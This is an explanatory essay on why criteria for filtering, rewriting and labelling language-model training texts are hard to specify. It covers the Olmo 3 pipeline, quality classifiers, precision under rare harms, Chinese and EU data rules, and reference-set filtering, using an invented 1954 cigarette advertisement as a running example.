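# Why criteria for filtering, amending or qualifying training texts are hard to specify

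## How training texts are selected, rewritten and labelled

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It acquires most of its ability in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. In pretraining, the program takes in a passage, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. This happens trillions of times. The passages come from a collection of texts called the corpus. Each unit of the corpus, usually the text of a single web page, is called a document. A model tends to reproduce whatever is common in its corpus, including errors and insults, so developers do not train on everything the web offers.

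Most open corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and distributes them free. It releases a new crawl about once a month. The October 2026 release contained 2.16 billion pages, and Common Crawl counts more than 300 billion in the whole archive. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, cited by Common Crawl, examined 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% had trained on a filtered version of this material.

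Few developers publish how they process their training texts. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) observed in *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark for comparing training sets, that even companies that release their models describe the training data only coarsely, if at all. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented a family of the institute's models and released the texts and code. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. A person reading one per minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about two million years to finish. The institute's programs completed the first round of filtering for roughly $11,300, or four to five cents per million documents.

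### Filtering, amending and qualifying

A developer who does not want to train on a document as it stands can filter, amend or qualify it. Filtering removes all or part of the document from the corpus. Amending changes its wording or content before training. Qualifying leaves the document as it is and attaches information to it, such as its source, a score or a warning.

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that a museum of advertising has put the following page online (the museum, the brand and the doctor are all fictitious):

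> Magazine advertisement, 1954
>
> "I tell my patients what I tell my own family," says Doctor Hale. "Larkfield cigarettes are gentle on the throat." Years of laboratory tests stand behind every pack. SMOKE LARKFIELD, THE DOCTOR'S CHOICE.
>
> Curator's note: The man in the white coat was an actor, and we know of no such tests. Smoking causes lung cancer, and studies had already linked the two when this advertisement ran.

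Suppose a page contains an advertisement that makes a false health claim and a note that corrects it. If a developer filters out the whole page, the corpus loses the correction along with the false claim. A program that works line by line might keep the note without the advertisement it comments on, or keep the advertisement without the correction.

Amending could turn Doctor Hale's second sentence into "In 1954 a tobacco company claimed that its cigarettes were gentle on the throat." That is true (within the example), but it is no longer a transcription, so it doesn't help anyone who wants the model to learn how such advertisements sounded.

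To qualify the page, a developer might put the line "Advertisement, 1954; health claims false" in front of it, so that the model trains on the warning together with the text. Or the developer might keep the label in a separate file and use it only to decide how often the page appears in training, so that the model never trains on the label itself.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) divides the methods differently, separating those that change how often a document occurs (not at all, once, several times) from those that change its contents. Under this division, deleting one line from the museum page is in the same group as rewriting the page.

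### The Olmo 3 pipeline

A program first has to extract the words of a web page from the code that lays it out. Li and colleagues found that using either of two extraction programs, instead of the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies, raised the resulting model's average test score by at least 2.5 points.

Ettinger and colleagues then applied seven groups of rules in sequence. Most are heuristics, or rules of thumb, about a text's surface features.

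| Step | What it removes | Documents removed (billions) | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Pages whose web address contains a word from a blocklist | 2.3 | 0.9% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 103.4 | 40.42% |
| Symbols | Documents with too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that largely repeat themselves | 32.1 | 12.53% |
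| Lines | Lines full of digits or stock phrases such as "items in cart", and documents with nothing left afterwards | 7.1 | 2.79% |
| Language | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 6.2 | 2.44% |
| Sentences | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or with a fifth or more of them suspect | 9.3 | 3.65% |
| Total | | 216.9 | 84.8% |

According to the accompanying text, the heuristics remove 76% of the pool and the English filter another 2.5%. That would leave more than 54 billion documents, but the stated remainder is 38.7 billion, about 15%. Most of the gap arises because the 76% covers only the first four rows of the table and omits the line and sentence rules, which remove a further 6.4%. A smaller mismatch remains, since subtracting 216.9 billion from 252.6 billion gives 35.7 billion, not 38.7 billion. The percentages in the table fit a starting pool of about 255.6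 billion, which yields the stated remainder, so the paper probably mixes two slightly different counts of the same pool. The discrepancy is about one per cent and does not affect how the pipeline works.

The individual rows are harder to interpret because a page that fails several rules counts only against the first. Earlier rules may already have removed many pages in other languages, so the 2.44% beside the language filter does not measure their share of the web.

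None of these rules concerns what a page asserts. Suppose the museum page is long enough to pass the length filter. It has six sentences, not counting the title, and the minimum is five, so it would be removed without the curator's two. The sentence rules treat a sentence with many capitalised words as suspect, and the limit is a fifth of the sentences on a page. One of the six is in capitals, which is within the limit. A second slogan in capitals would put the page over it, and the correction about lung cancer would be lost because of how slogans were printed in the 1950s. Ettinger and colleagues kept the rule because tests on models showed that it improved the dataset. That is a reasonable ground for a rule applied to billions of pages, but it has little bearing on whether this page should be kept.

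Deduplication comes next, because successive crawls overlap. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion have addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Deleting exact copies reduced the Olmo 3 pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents.

Near-copies are more difficult, since nobody can compare every pair among so many documents. Ettinger and colleagues used a technique called MinHash. Let *s* be the similarity of two documents: the number of five-token sequences that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in either. MinHash computes 286 numerical fingerprints for each document, in such a way that any given fingerprint of the two documents coincides with probability *s*. It arranges them in 26 groups of 11. Two documents become candidates for removal if all 11 fingerprints coincide in at least one group,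 and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − *s*¹¹)²⁶.

For *s* = 0.8 this is about 90%, and for *s* = 0.6 about 9%. A second, more exact check then rules out candidates that are not similar enough. The process keeps only the most recently crawled document in each remaining cluster. So if another site had reposted a long museum page, cutting only a one-line warning, and the crawler reached the repost later, the process would keep the version without the warning. After this step 9.8 billion documents remained, and a third pass, which cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, left 9.7 billion.

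After filtering, the pipeline qualified the remaining documents by labelling them. One classifier assigned each document to one of 24 topics, and another scored its quality by its resemblance to example texts that the team had picked. The labels sorted the documents into 480 bins, 24 topics by 20 quality tiers, without removing any. To put together the training mix, the team then discarded the lowest 40% within each topic and repeated the best documents up to seven times. The mix lists 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty in the original pool. The team used the labels for this sampling but did not add them to the training text. Common Crawl now distributes similar quality and category labels from IBM so that other developers can filter by them.

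Amending begins in midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens after pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues used language models to rewrite web pages about mathematics for one dataset and to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions for another. A trial run on equal parts rewritten mathematics pages and ordinary web text raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 27.4 points. A similar run with the original pages raised it by about 15 points, calculated from the paper's per-token figures, although that run used more mathematics text.

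### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of the steps above have two parts, which Albalak and colleagues distinguish formally. A function *v* assigns each document *x* a numerical score *v*(*x*). A second rule turns the score into a decision, often with a threshold, such as "keep *x* only if *v*(*x*) is greater than 0.9". The score can be very crude, such as 1 for a document of more than ten tokens and 0 for any other. In Olmo 3, the language classifier scores each document for English, and the threshold is 0.65.

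Wherever the threshold lies, some documents end up on the wrong side. Imagine a filter that should flag pages promoting cigarettes. If it flags the museum page, that is a false positive, at least for anyone who thinks that the page documents a promotion and does not engage in one. If it passes over a blog post that praises smoking in slang, that is a false negative. Two ratios describe how common such errors are:

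- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really have the property.
- Recall is the share of documents with the property that the filter flags.

A developer can usually raise recall by flagging more readily, at the price of more false positives and so of lower precision.

For the topic "adult content", the Olmo 3 classifier has a precision of 0.894 and a recall of 0.575. Out of 1,000 pages that belong to the topic, it finds 575 and misses 425, and it wrongly adds about 68 pages from other topics. For history and geography, which is presumably where the museum page belongs, precision is 0.698 and recall 0.574. Ettinger and colleagues measured this on 20,000 documents that were not used to train the classifier. The reference labels appear to come from larger language models, not people, so the pages that "really have the property" are those that a larger model labelled that way.

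### Judging the result

Precision and recall measure a filter's performance, but developers ultimately want to know whether the corpus produces a better model. They commonly measure this in two ways.

The first is loss on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in that text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. Lower is better. If the model assigned every token a probability of one quarter, the loss (with natural logarithms) would be 1.39; at one half it would be 0.69. Ettinger and colleagues use a variant, bits per byte, which divides the total for a passage by its length in bytes instead of tokens.

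The second measure is accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Li and colleagues train a model on each candidate corpus with the same recipe and then test it on 53 tasks. For their main averages, they rescale each task so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. On a test with four options per question, 64% correct becomes 0.52. Small models often do no better than chance on hard questions, so accuracy is a poor guide in small-scale experiments. For those, Ettinger and colleagues instead measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte.

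The choice of held-out text or questions affects which corpus comes out best. Ettinger and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters on differently weighted mixtures of the same sources and measured them in bits per byte, where lower is better. The mixture tuned for programming reached 0.481 on code and 0.986 on general questions. The mixture tuned for general questions reached 0.535 on code and 0.972 on general questions. Both did better than the unweighted pool, which reached 0.592 and 1.017, but each beat the other only on the task it was tuned for.

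Albalak and colleagues formally define data selection as aiming to maximise or minimise some quantity of the trained model, so a document matters only through its effect on that quantity. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had limited value for choosing training data. Yet a person who reads the museum page can tell at once that it reports a false claim and corrects it, and a benchmark average can't show whether a filter handled that page correctly. People can't read every document, so filtering relies on rules that can be run on all of them. This leaves open what must be true of a rule before it can replace a reader's judgement.

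## What it takes to turn a judgement into a rule

A program can take over a reader's judgement only after somebody has turned that judgement into an operational criterion. This is a rule that gives a decision on every document, from information the program has, at a cost the developer can pay for the whole corpus. Such a rule has to meet four demands:

1. The available text contains the answer.
2. Competent raters agree on the answer.
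3. The developer can afford to apply the rule to every document.
4. The errors are tolerable at the scale of the corpus.

The museum page meets the first demand only because the curator added a note identifying Doctor Hale as an actor. Nothing in the advertisement itself reveals this. Other facts about a document never appear in its words, such as whether the people it names agreed to appear in it. Even the genre can be unclear from the text alone. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) had people sort web pages into types such as news, blogs and comments for *Data, Data Everywhere*, a guide to building training sets published by the chip maker Nvidia. The raters were told that they might need the web address to recognise a blog or a comment. A classifier that receives only the extracted text doesn't have that address.

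Agreement matters because a program has no right answer to learn if two careful people read the same page and disagree. Reaching agreement takes work even when right answers exist. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes how specialists in medicine and law wrote test questions meant to have unambiguous answers. A second specialist answered each question without seeing the first specialist's answer, and a third reviewed the disagreements. The process corrected about 20% of the original entries, often because a question was ambiguous or lacked a condition. Questions about harm have no textbook answers, so they leave more room for disagreement.

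The third demand can rule out a good tool. Perspective API, an online service that scores texts for toxicity, limits requests so tightly that Parmar and colleagues could not use it on billions of documents. They instead trained a classifier to imitate it, using 320,000 labelled examples. On 500 documents with human labels, the classifier had a 0.83 probability of scoring a toxic document higher than a non-toxic one, compared with 0.85 for Perspective API. They could therefore score every page with little loss of accuracy.

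### The property and its proxy

The fourth demand is harder to meet than it looks, because an error is a departure from the property the developer cares about, and nobody can count a rule's errors without first saying what that property is.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow terms for this from the social sciences. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, and the step from the abstraction to a measurement is called operationalisation. The simplest kind uses a proxy, such as income for status. Even this assumes that status and income are related in a known way and that the income figure is right.

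The second assumption can fail even when the records are accurate. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch investigation of the British benefits system, which measured monthly income by adding up the wages a claimant received within a one-month window. Someone who earns £1,000 a month might be paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. If both payments fell in the same window, the system would cut the benefit as if the person earned £2,000 a month, even though each payment was recorded correctly.

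Quality, harm and bias are constructs in this sense, but anyone can count the sentences on a page. The Olmo 3 rule that removes pages with fewer than five sentences therefore meets the first three demands almost perfectly. The answer is in the text, people agree on it except where an abbreviation makes a sentence boundary unclear, and counting takes almost no compute. But meeting these demands doesn't make the rule a measure of quality. That depends on its construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture.

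*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains reliability as the stability of scores when someone repeats the measurement. A fixed classifier is normally reliable in this sense, because it gives the same document the same score every time, but its scores can still be wrong and therefore not valid.

Some disputes about a measure are disputes about what should be measured. Jacobs and Wallach argue this for fairness, which people understand in several conflicting ways. Rival formulas for fairness often measure different things, so choosing between them means choosing between values. The same can happen with a filter for harmful text. If one developer wants to remove every racial slur and another only slurs aimed at somebody, they first have to decide which of the two to measure, and more labelled examples won't settle that.

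### From a purpose to a threshold

A developer who wants a rule for quality usually starts with a purpose, writes a definition, collects labels, trains a small classifier and sets a threshold. *Data, Data Everywhere*, by Parmar and colleagues, describes its quality classifier in enough detail to show what gets lost between the purpose and the threshold.

They wanted a training set that produces a more capable model, and they measured capability mainly as average accuracy on six sets of test questions, so abilities those questions don't test didn't count. The choice of measure can greatly change how models rank. Yandex ranked a group of trial models twice, once by their loss on held-out documents from the training corpus and once by their average benchmark score, and agreement between the two rankings was only 42%. When the team instead measured loss on specially selected code, benchmark texts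 or web pages, agreement rose to between 87% and 94%. Yandex used these models to find good training settings, not to compare filters, but developers use held-out loss for both.

The written definition has three levels. High-quality text is grammatical, well written and coherent, and has "useful content". It has no missing punctuation, incomplete sentences or boilerplate (stock text such as menus and cookie notices). Medium-quality text has minor errors and may jump between topics, but more than half of it should be useful. Low-quality text is ungrammatical, incoherent or mostly useless. Any pornographic, profane or toxic content makes a text "de facto low quality", however well written it is.

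Most of this definition concerns form. It doesn't mention truth, so the Larkfield advertisement could be rated high without its correction, unless a rater decided that a false health claim can't be useful. On a strict reading, the museum page with the correction would not be rated high, because its heading, "Magazine advertisement, 1954", is not a complete sentence. A table of boiling points would fail for the same reason. The word "useful" expresses nearly all of the original purpose, but raters must decide what a text should be useful for.

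The clause on toxic content makes the label "low" depend on a second property. A careful court report that quotes a threat can get the same label as a page of broken sentences, and a developer who sees only the label can't tell which kind of text it describes.

Three raters from the company Surge AI labelled 25,000 web pages, and Parmar and colleagues trained the classifier only on pages where the raters agreed. (Their wording, "at least greater than 2 annotators in agreement", leaves it unclear whether two were enough.) This makes the labels cleaner, but it also means the classifier never trains on pages that split the raters, even though it will have to classify every such page in the corpus.

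The classifier is a small language model trained to predict the label from the text. It matched the raters' labels on 83% of 23,000 further pages, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was. Parmar and colleagues report that the vast majority of web pages come out as medium. If the test pages were similar, a program that always answered "medium" would also have done well. The figure also measures only agreement with the raters, so it can't be used to check whether the definition left anything out.

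The last step turns a score into an action, and a page that barely counts as high gets the same treatment as an excellent one. In their main test of these labels, Parmar and colleagues used them to decide how often to draw on each group of documents, rather than simply deleting the low pages. This raised the average benchmark score of a model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from 56.81 to 57.88.

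The evidence that such a classifier is a valid measure of quality is stronger for some components of construct validity than for others. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in search rankings, lists the seven components that Jacobs and Wallach distinguish.

| Component | Question | Evidence for the quality classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes for grammar and coherence, less so for the ban on incomplete sentences |
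| Content validity | Does it cover all relevant aspects of the construct? | No, since truth is missing |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | It largely agrees with an older quality filter |
| Discriminant validity | What else does it capture? | Offensive content, by definition |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes? | Benchmark scores rose by about one point |
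| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what people already believed? | Science, health and law rank high, adult sites low |
| Consequential validity | What follows from using it? | This depends on which pages a developer removes |

The agreement with the older filter is weaker evidence than it looks. That filter scores a page by its perplexity, which is how improbable its words are under a simple model trained on texts from trusted sources. Both measures probably favour fluent standard prose, so they could agree while making the same mistakes.

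The "sensitive subjects" group, mostly news reports on topics such as war and protest, had the third-highest share of high-quality pages of any subject, but the separate toxicity classifier also rated it as highly toxic. Under the written definition, no page can be both high-quality and toxic. Either the two classifiers gave their high ratings to different pages within the group, or one classifier's ratings did not follow the definition. Parmar and colleagues see the result as an example of how a toxicity filter can remove good documents.

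### When the property is rare

Suppose that a corpus has a billion documents, that 1% of them are harmful, and that a classifier is right about 95% of the harmful documents and 95% of the harmless ones. There are 10 million harmful documents, of which the classifier removes 9.5 million. There are 990 million harmless ones, and it wrongly removes 5% of those, or 49.5 million. Precision is therefore

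9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%.

Five out of six removed documents were harmless. Nothing is wrong with the classifier. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, its precision would be 95%, and a developer who looked only at that test would have no warning. In general, if a share *b* of the corpus is harmful, the classifier catches a share *r* of the harmful documents and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then precision is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The rarer the property, the more the second term dominates:

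| Harmful share of the corpus | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 million | 45 million | 68% |
| 1% | 9.5 million | 49.5 million | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 million | 49.95 million | 2% |

The classifier would have to label 99.9% of the harmless documents correctly to reach 90% precision in the middle row without catching fewer harmful ones.

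Whether 16% is tolerable depends on what the developer wants. The filter cuts the harmful share of the remaining corpus from 1% to about 0.05%, but it also removes one harmless document in twenty. Ettinger and colleagues discarded about 85% of their pool in their first round of filtering, so a further 5% may seem a small loss.

It is a small price only if the errors fall more or less at random. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with body height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus some error,

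*ĥ*ₙ = *h* + *ε*ₙ,

and if the errors are as likely to go up as down, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Men and women both exaggerate, men more often and by more, and no number of profiles will average that away.

If a filter wrongly removes 49.5 million documents at random, the harmless part of the corpus shrinks slightly but otherwise changes little. If the filter reacts to words that are common in one subject, the same number of errors is enough to remove that subject entirely. The history of medicine, for example, might account for 20 million documents, and the filter could delete all of them while still classifying about 95% of harmless documents correctly. Accuracy across the whole corpus is the same in both cases, so a developer who wants to know whether the errors are tolerable also has to measure them by subject,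 source and type of writer.

### What a better classifier costs

One remedy is to run a second classifier on the 59 million flagged documents. If it is also right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the first one's, it flags about 9 million harmful documents and only 2.5 million harmless ones. Precision rises to 78%, and the second classifier has to process just 6% of the corpus. The errors are probably not fully independent, though, because developers often train both classifiers on the same labels. The second classifier also can't recover the half million harmful documents that the first one missed.

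Yandex used this arrangement, known as a cascade, for the opposite purpose, to find pages worth keeping for their useful facts. Its engineers had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two performed about equally well on the usual classification metrics, but they ranked documents differently, especially those that the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the training corpus produced the most consistent gains on benchmarks. Yandex concluded that the smaller classifier had been rejecting valuable pages, which the classification metrics alone would not have shown.

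Running the 8-billion-parameter classifier on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, or over eight days on a thousand graphics processors. So Yandex first ran classifiers that needed less compute, set to let through nearly everything that might be relevant, which left only about 5% of the corpus for the largest one. This cascade kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute. The report does not define "relevant" here, but it most naturally means whatever the largest classifier would label relevant. If so, the 95% measures how closely the cascade matches that classifier and does not account for the classifier's own mistakes.

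Before building the cascade, Yandex had checked where useful pages were going missing. Its engineers took questions from a factual benchmark, searched the web for pages that helped to answer them, and confirmed in training runs that adding such pages raised the score. Then they looked for the pages in their own corpus:

- 35% had survived the final selection.
- 24% were in the raw corpus, but filters had discarded them.
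- 41% had never entered the raw corpus.

The raw corpus contained only 59% of the useful pages, and 35% remained after filtering, so the filters had removed about two in five of the useful pages that reached them. Even a perfect filter could not have raised coverage above 59%. Yandex both doubled the raw corpus and loosened the filters. These figures apply only to pages that help answer factual questions like those in the benchmark. A similar check for good prose or rare dialects would need its own way of deciding which pages are useful.

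### Thresholds in Chinese and European rules

Regulators have also tried to write criteria for training data. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, set numerical limits for AI services open to the public in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). Developers must sample each source before collecting from it and check it again afterwards. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy information".

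They must also filter the corpus, which then has to pass two spot checks against a list of 31 risks. The list includes incitement to subvert state power, age discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. In the manual check, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of all the risks. The technical check uses keyword lists and classifiers on at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

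The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, adopted these figures and has been in effect since 1 November 2025. It applies the spot checks separately to text, images, audio and video. In 2024 the two pass rates were requirements and the list of risks was binding, but the rates and the list are now in appendices marked "for reference". The 5% limit and the duty to filter all training data are still in the main text.

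The manual check is a practical way to avoid reviewing a whole corpus. With a random sample of 4,000 items and a true pass rate of 96%, the measured rate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the true one, whether the corpus has a million documents or a billion. The standard is also explicit about how much error it tolerates. The 2024 version requires developers to filter out all illegal and unhealthy information, but a corpus of a billion documents can pass the manual check even if 40 million of them would fail it.

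Classifier checks are less convincing. The classifier from the calculation above would flag 5.9% of a source in which only 1% of documents are harmful. A developer who relied on it would have to reject the source under the 5% rule, although most of the flagged documents are harmless. The classifier would flag 5% of the documents even in a source with nothing harmful in it. If the developer uses the same classifier to filter the data and then to run the technical check, every remaining document passes, including the half million harmful ones that the classifier missed. TC260-003 does not require different classifiers for the two steps, so only the manual check is sure to provide an independent judgement.

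Some of the 31 risks are not visible in a text, since a document does not normally show whether it discloses a trade secret or uses someone's likeness without permission. Others are visible but open to dispute, such as harm to the national image or a violation of business ethics. The 2025 standard calls for developers to write rules for their own annotators. This may produce agreement within one company, but two companies could write different rules and both comply. The Chinese provisions therefore do well on cost and are explicit about tolerable error, but they do not meet the first two demands for part of the list.

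According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the European Union's AI Act instead requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. The data must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's original proposal required representative, error-free data without these qualifications, a standard no large corpus could have met. The final wording is achievable, but it sets no numerical threshold for when the data are good enough.

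It also leaves open what an error is. In a table of patients' ages, a wrong age is an error. On the museum page, Doctor Hale's claim is false but accurately transcribed, so whether it counts as an error depends on whether the data are supposed to be true or to be a faithful record. "Representative" is ambiguous too, since a corpus can represent documents, speakers or views. The reference to the intended purpose helps with a system that sorts job applications, but much less with a general pretraining corpus, which has no single purpose.

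Article 10 covers high-risk AI systems, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), a presentation by the head of a European standards group, so it is not aimed at such a corpus. It also does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for high-risk systems built into products under EU safety legislation start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

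Article 10 also obliges developers to look for biases and gaps in their data. Yandex's search for missing pages is one example of a check for gaps. But the article requires a good result without giving a rule that a program could run. It meets none of the four demands, so developers still have to supply the definition, the raters, the classifier and the threshold.

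## Quality as resemblance to trusted text and as a score

Developers use the word "quality" for at least five different properties of a document. A document can be strong on one of them and weak on another, as these invented examples show:

| Property | Question | Strong here, weak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form | Are the sentences complete and grammatical? | A horoscope: flawless sentences, hardly any information |
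| Resemblance to a reference set | Does it read like texts the developer trusts? | A hoax written as an encyclopedia article: no use to a teacher |
| Educational value | Could a teacher use it in class? | A counting rhyme: useful in class, nothing like an encyclopedia |
| Density of information | How many facts does it give per hundred words? | A railway timetable: full of facts, without a single sentence |
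| Usefulness for benchmarks | Does training on it raise test scores? | A bare answer key: may raise scores, explains nothing |

A developer can observe the last property only by training and testing a model, so filters use the others as proxies. Li and colleagues compared several such filters under the same conditions. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the web text that each filter selected and averaged the rescaled accuracy (out of 100) over 22 tasks. With only simple heuristics and deduplication, the average was 27.5. Keeping only the top fifth of pages ranked by their links lowered it to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6, and keeping pages with predictable wording raised it to 29.0. A classifier that measured resemblance to a reference set gave the best result, 30.2.

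### Correct form

Correct form comes closest to something a program can count. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses only word frequencies. In English, function words such as "the" and "is" are very common, content words such as "president" are rarer, and well-formed prose mixes the two in fairly steady proportions. The method measures how common each token is in the corpus. For each document, it computes the average of the logarithms of these frequencies and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves. It discards documents for which either number is far from the corpus median. A page of line breaks has far too high an average, and a page of stray symbols far too low. A list of nouns can have a normal average, but its standard deviation is abnormal.

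This took 15 minutes on a corpus of 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU-hours for a perplexity filter. Models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the selected half of the corpus averaged 9.2 on 20 benchmarks, rescaled in the same way. They averaged 8.2 with the perplexity filter and 5.8 with neither filter.

The horoscope would pass. A less obvious problem appeared when Seo and colleagues mixed articles from the Chinese Wikipedia into English text. When the Chinese part was 1% the size of the English, nearly all of it fell among the tenth of documents with the most unusual averages. Once it exceeded 20%, only about a tenth of it did, which is what random removal would give. The articles were equally well formed in both cases. Seo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. That is a reasonable argument about what a model can learn,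 but the rule still partly measures how common a kind of text is in the corpus, so a page can fail even if it has no mistakes.

### Resemblance as a likelihood ratio

A developer who filters by resemblance collects texts that seem good instead of defining quality in words. The developer then trains a classifier to tell those texts apart from ordinary web pages, scores every page and keeps the highest-scoring share.

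To see what the score measures, let p_HQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set (HQ stands for "high quality") and p_LQ(x) the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text ("low quality"). The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the reference set is

s(x) = ½ p_HQ(x) / (½ p_HQ(x) + ½ p_LQ(x)) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

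An ideal classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing above and below by p_LQ(x) gives

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x).

The score rises whenever r rises, so sorting documents by score is the same as sorting them by r, the likelihood ratio. (Unequal numbers of training documents would change the scores but not the order.) Two invented documents show what follows, with probabilities in millionths:

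| Document | p_HQ | p_LQ | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the reference set and on the web | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Uncommon in the reference set, very rare on the web | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |

The upper document is eight times as typical of the reference set, but it scores lower because text like it is also common on the web. A document therefore scores higher for being unlike ordinary web text as well as for resembling the reference set.

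Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, made this argument and tested what it implies. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a public collection of web text, with several reference sets, including OpenOrca (instructions with model-written answers) and KnowledgePile (a million documents from specialist fields). For each reference set, they trained models of 350 million parameters on larger or smaller shares of the top-scoring pages and tested them on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

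For most reference sets, keeping a smaller share raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, perhaps because the selection had become too specialised.

The models mostly did not become better at predicting the reference set, though they should have if these gains came from selecting text like it. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the reference set first fell and then rose. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered web pages did. The loss fell steadily only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference set.

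For a model that reproduces its training distribution perfectly, this loss has two parts:

loss on the reference set = H(HQ) + KL(HQ ‖ selected text).

H is the entropy of the reference set, which no filter changes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected text is from the reference set. A rising loss therefore means that the filter has moved the corpus away from the texts it was supposed to resemble. A model of 350 million parameters is imperfect, so its loss measures this distance only roughly, but well enough to show a curve changing direction.

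Nait Saada and colleagues found the reason by dividing the reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. Part of any reference set looks like ordinary web text. A filter that keeps only pages with r above some threshold removes everything resembling that part, however common such text is in the reference set.

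They argue that the benefit comes from this hidden selection, because the web contains a lot of noise and the reference texts that look like it are probably the worse ones. Two further experiments support this. In the first, further training an existing model of 1.3 billion parameters on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy results in a way that training on all of KnowledgePile did not. The second used a method that picks web pages so that the selection as a whole matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the selected pages resembled it more closely than the classifier's did, since models trained on them predicted OpenOrca better, but those models answered fewer ARC-Easy questions correctly.

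Their most surprising claim is that filtered web text can be better than the reference set even when the reference set is large enough to train on. Testing this required a very large reference set, so they used the 20% of web pages that scored highest against OpenOrca. A model trained on these pages reached 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the same pages as the reference set for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages ranked by that classifier reached 53.8%. But this reference set was itself filtered web text, so the comparison can't show that filtered web text is better training data than a large library of carefully edited books.

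When Li and colleagues replaced a third of their best filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, programming code and answers from a question site, the average benchmark score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. The same replacement raised the score when the web text came from a weaker filter, in one case from 23.7 to 25.9. Adding trusted text may therefore do little more than make up for poor filtering, at least on benchmarks that mostly test general language understanding.

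### A test of whether the scores form a quality scale

People read a quality score as a position on a scale from bad text to good, and Nait Saada and colleagues proposed a test of that reading. Take two datasets, A and B, and train one model on each, with equal amounts of text. A is "better conditioned" than B if the model trained on A predicts the texts in B at least as well as the model trained on B does:

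L(model trained on A, B) ≤ L(model trained on B, B),

where L(model, B) is the model's loss on B. With perfect training this could never be a strict improvement, because nothing prepares a model for B better than B. Real training is imperfect, however, and clean text can be easier to learn from.

To check that the test can succeed, they tried it on mixtures with an obvious right order, made by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents. A model trained on a cleaner mixture usually predicted a more scrambled mixture better than a model trained on that scrambled mixture did, so the test recovered the order apart from a few exceptions at the ends of the scale.

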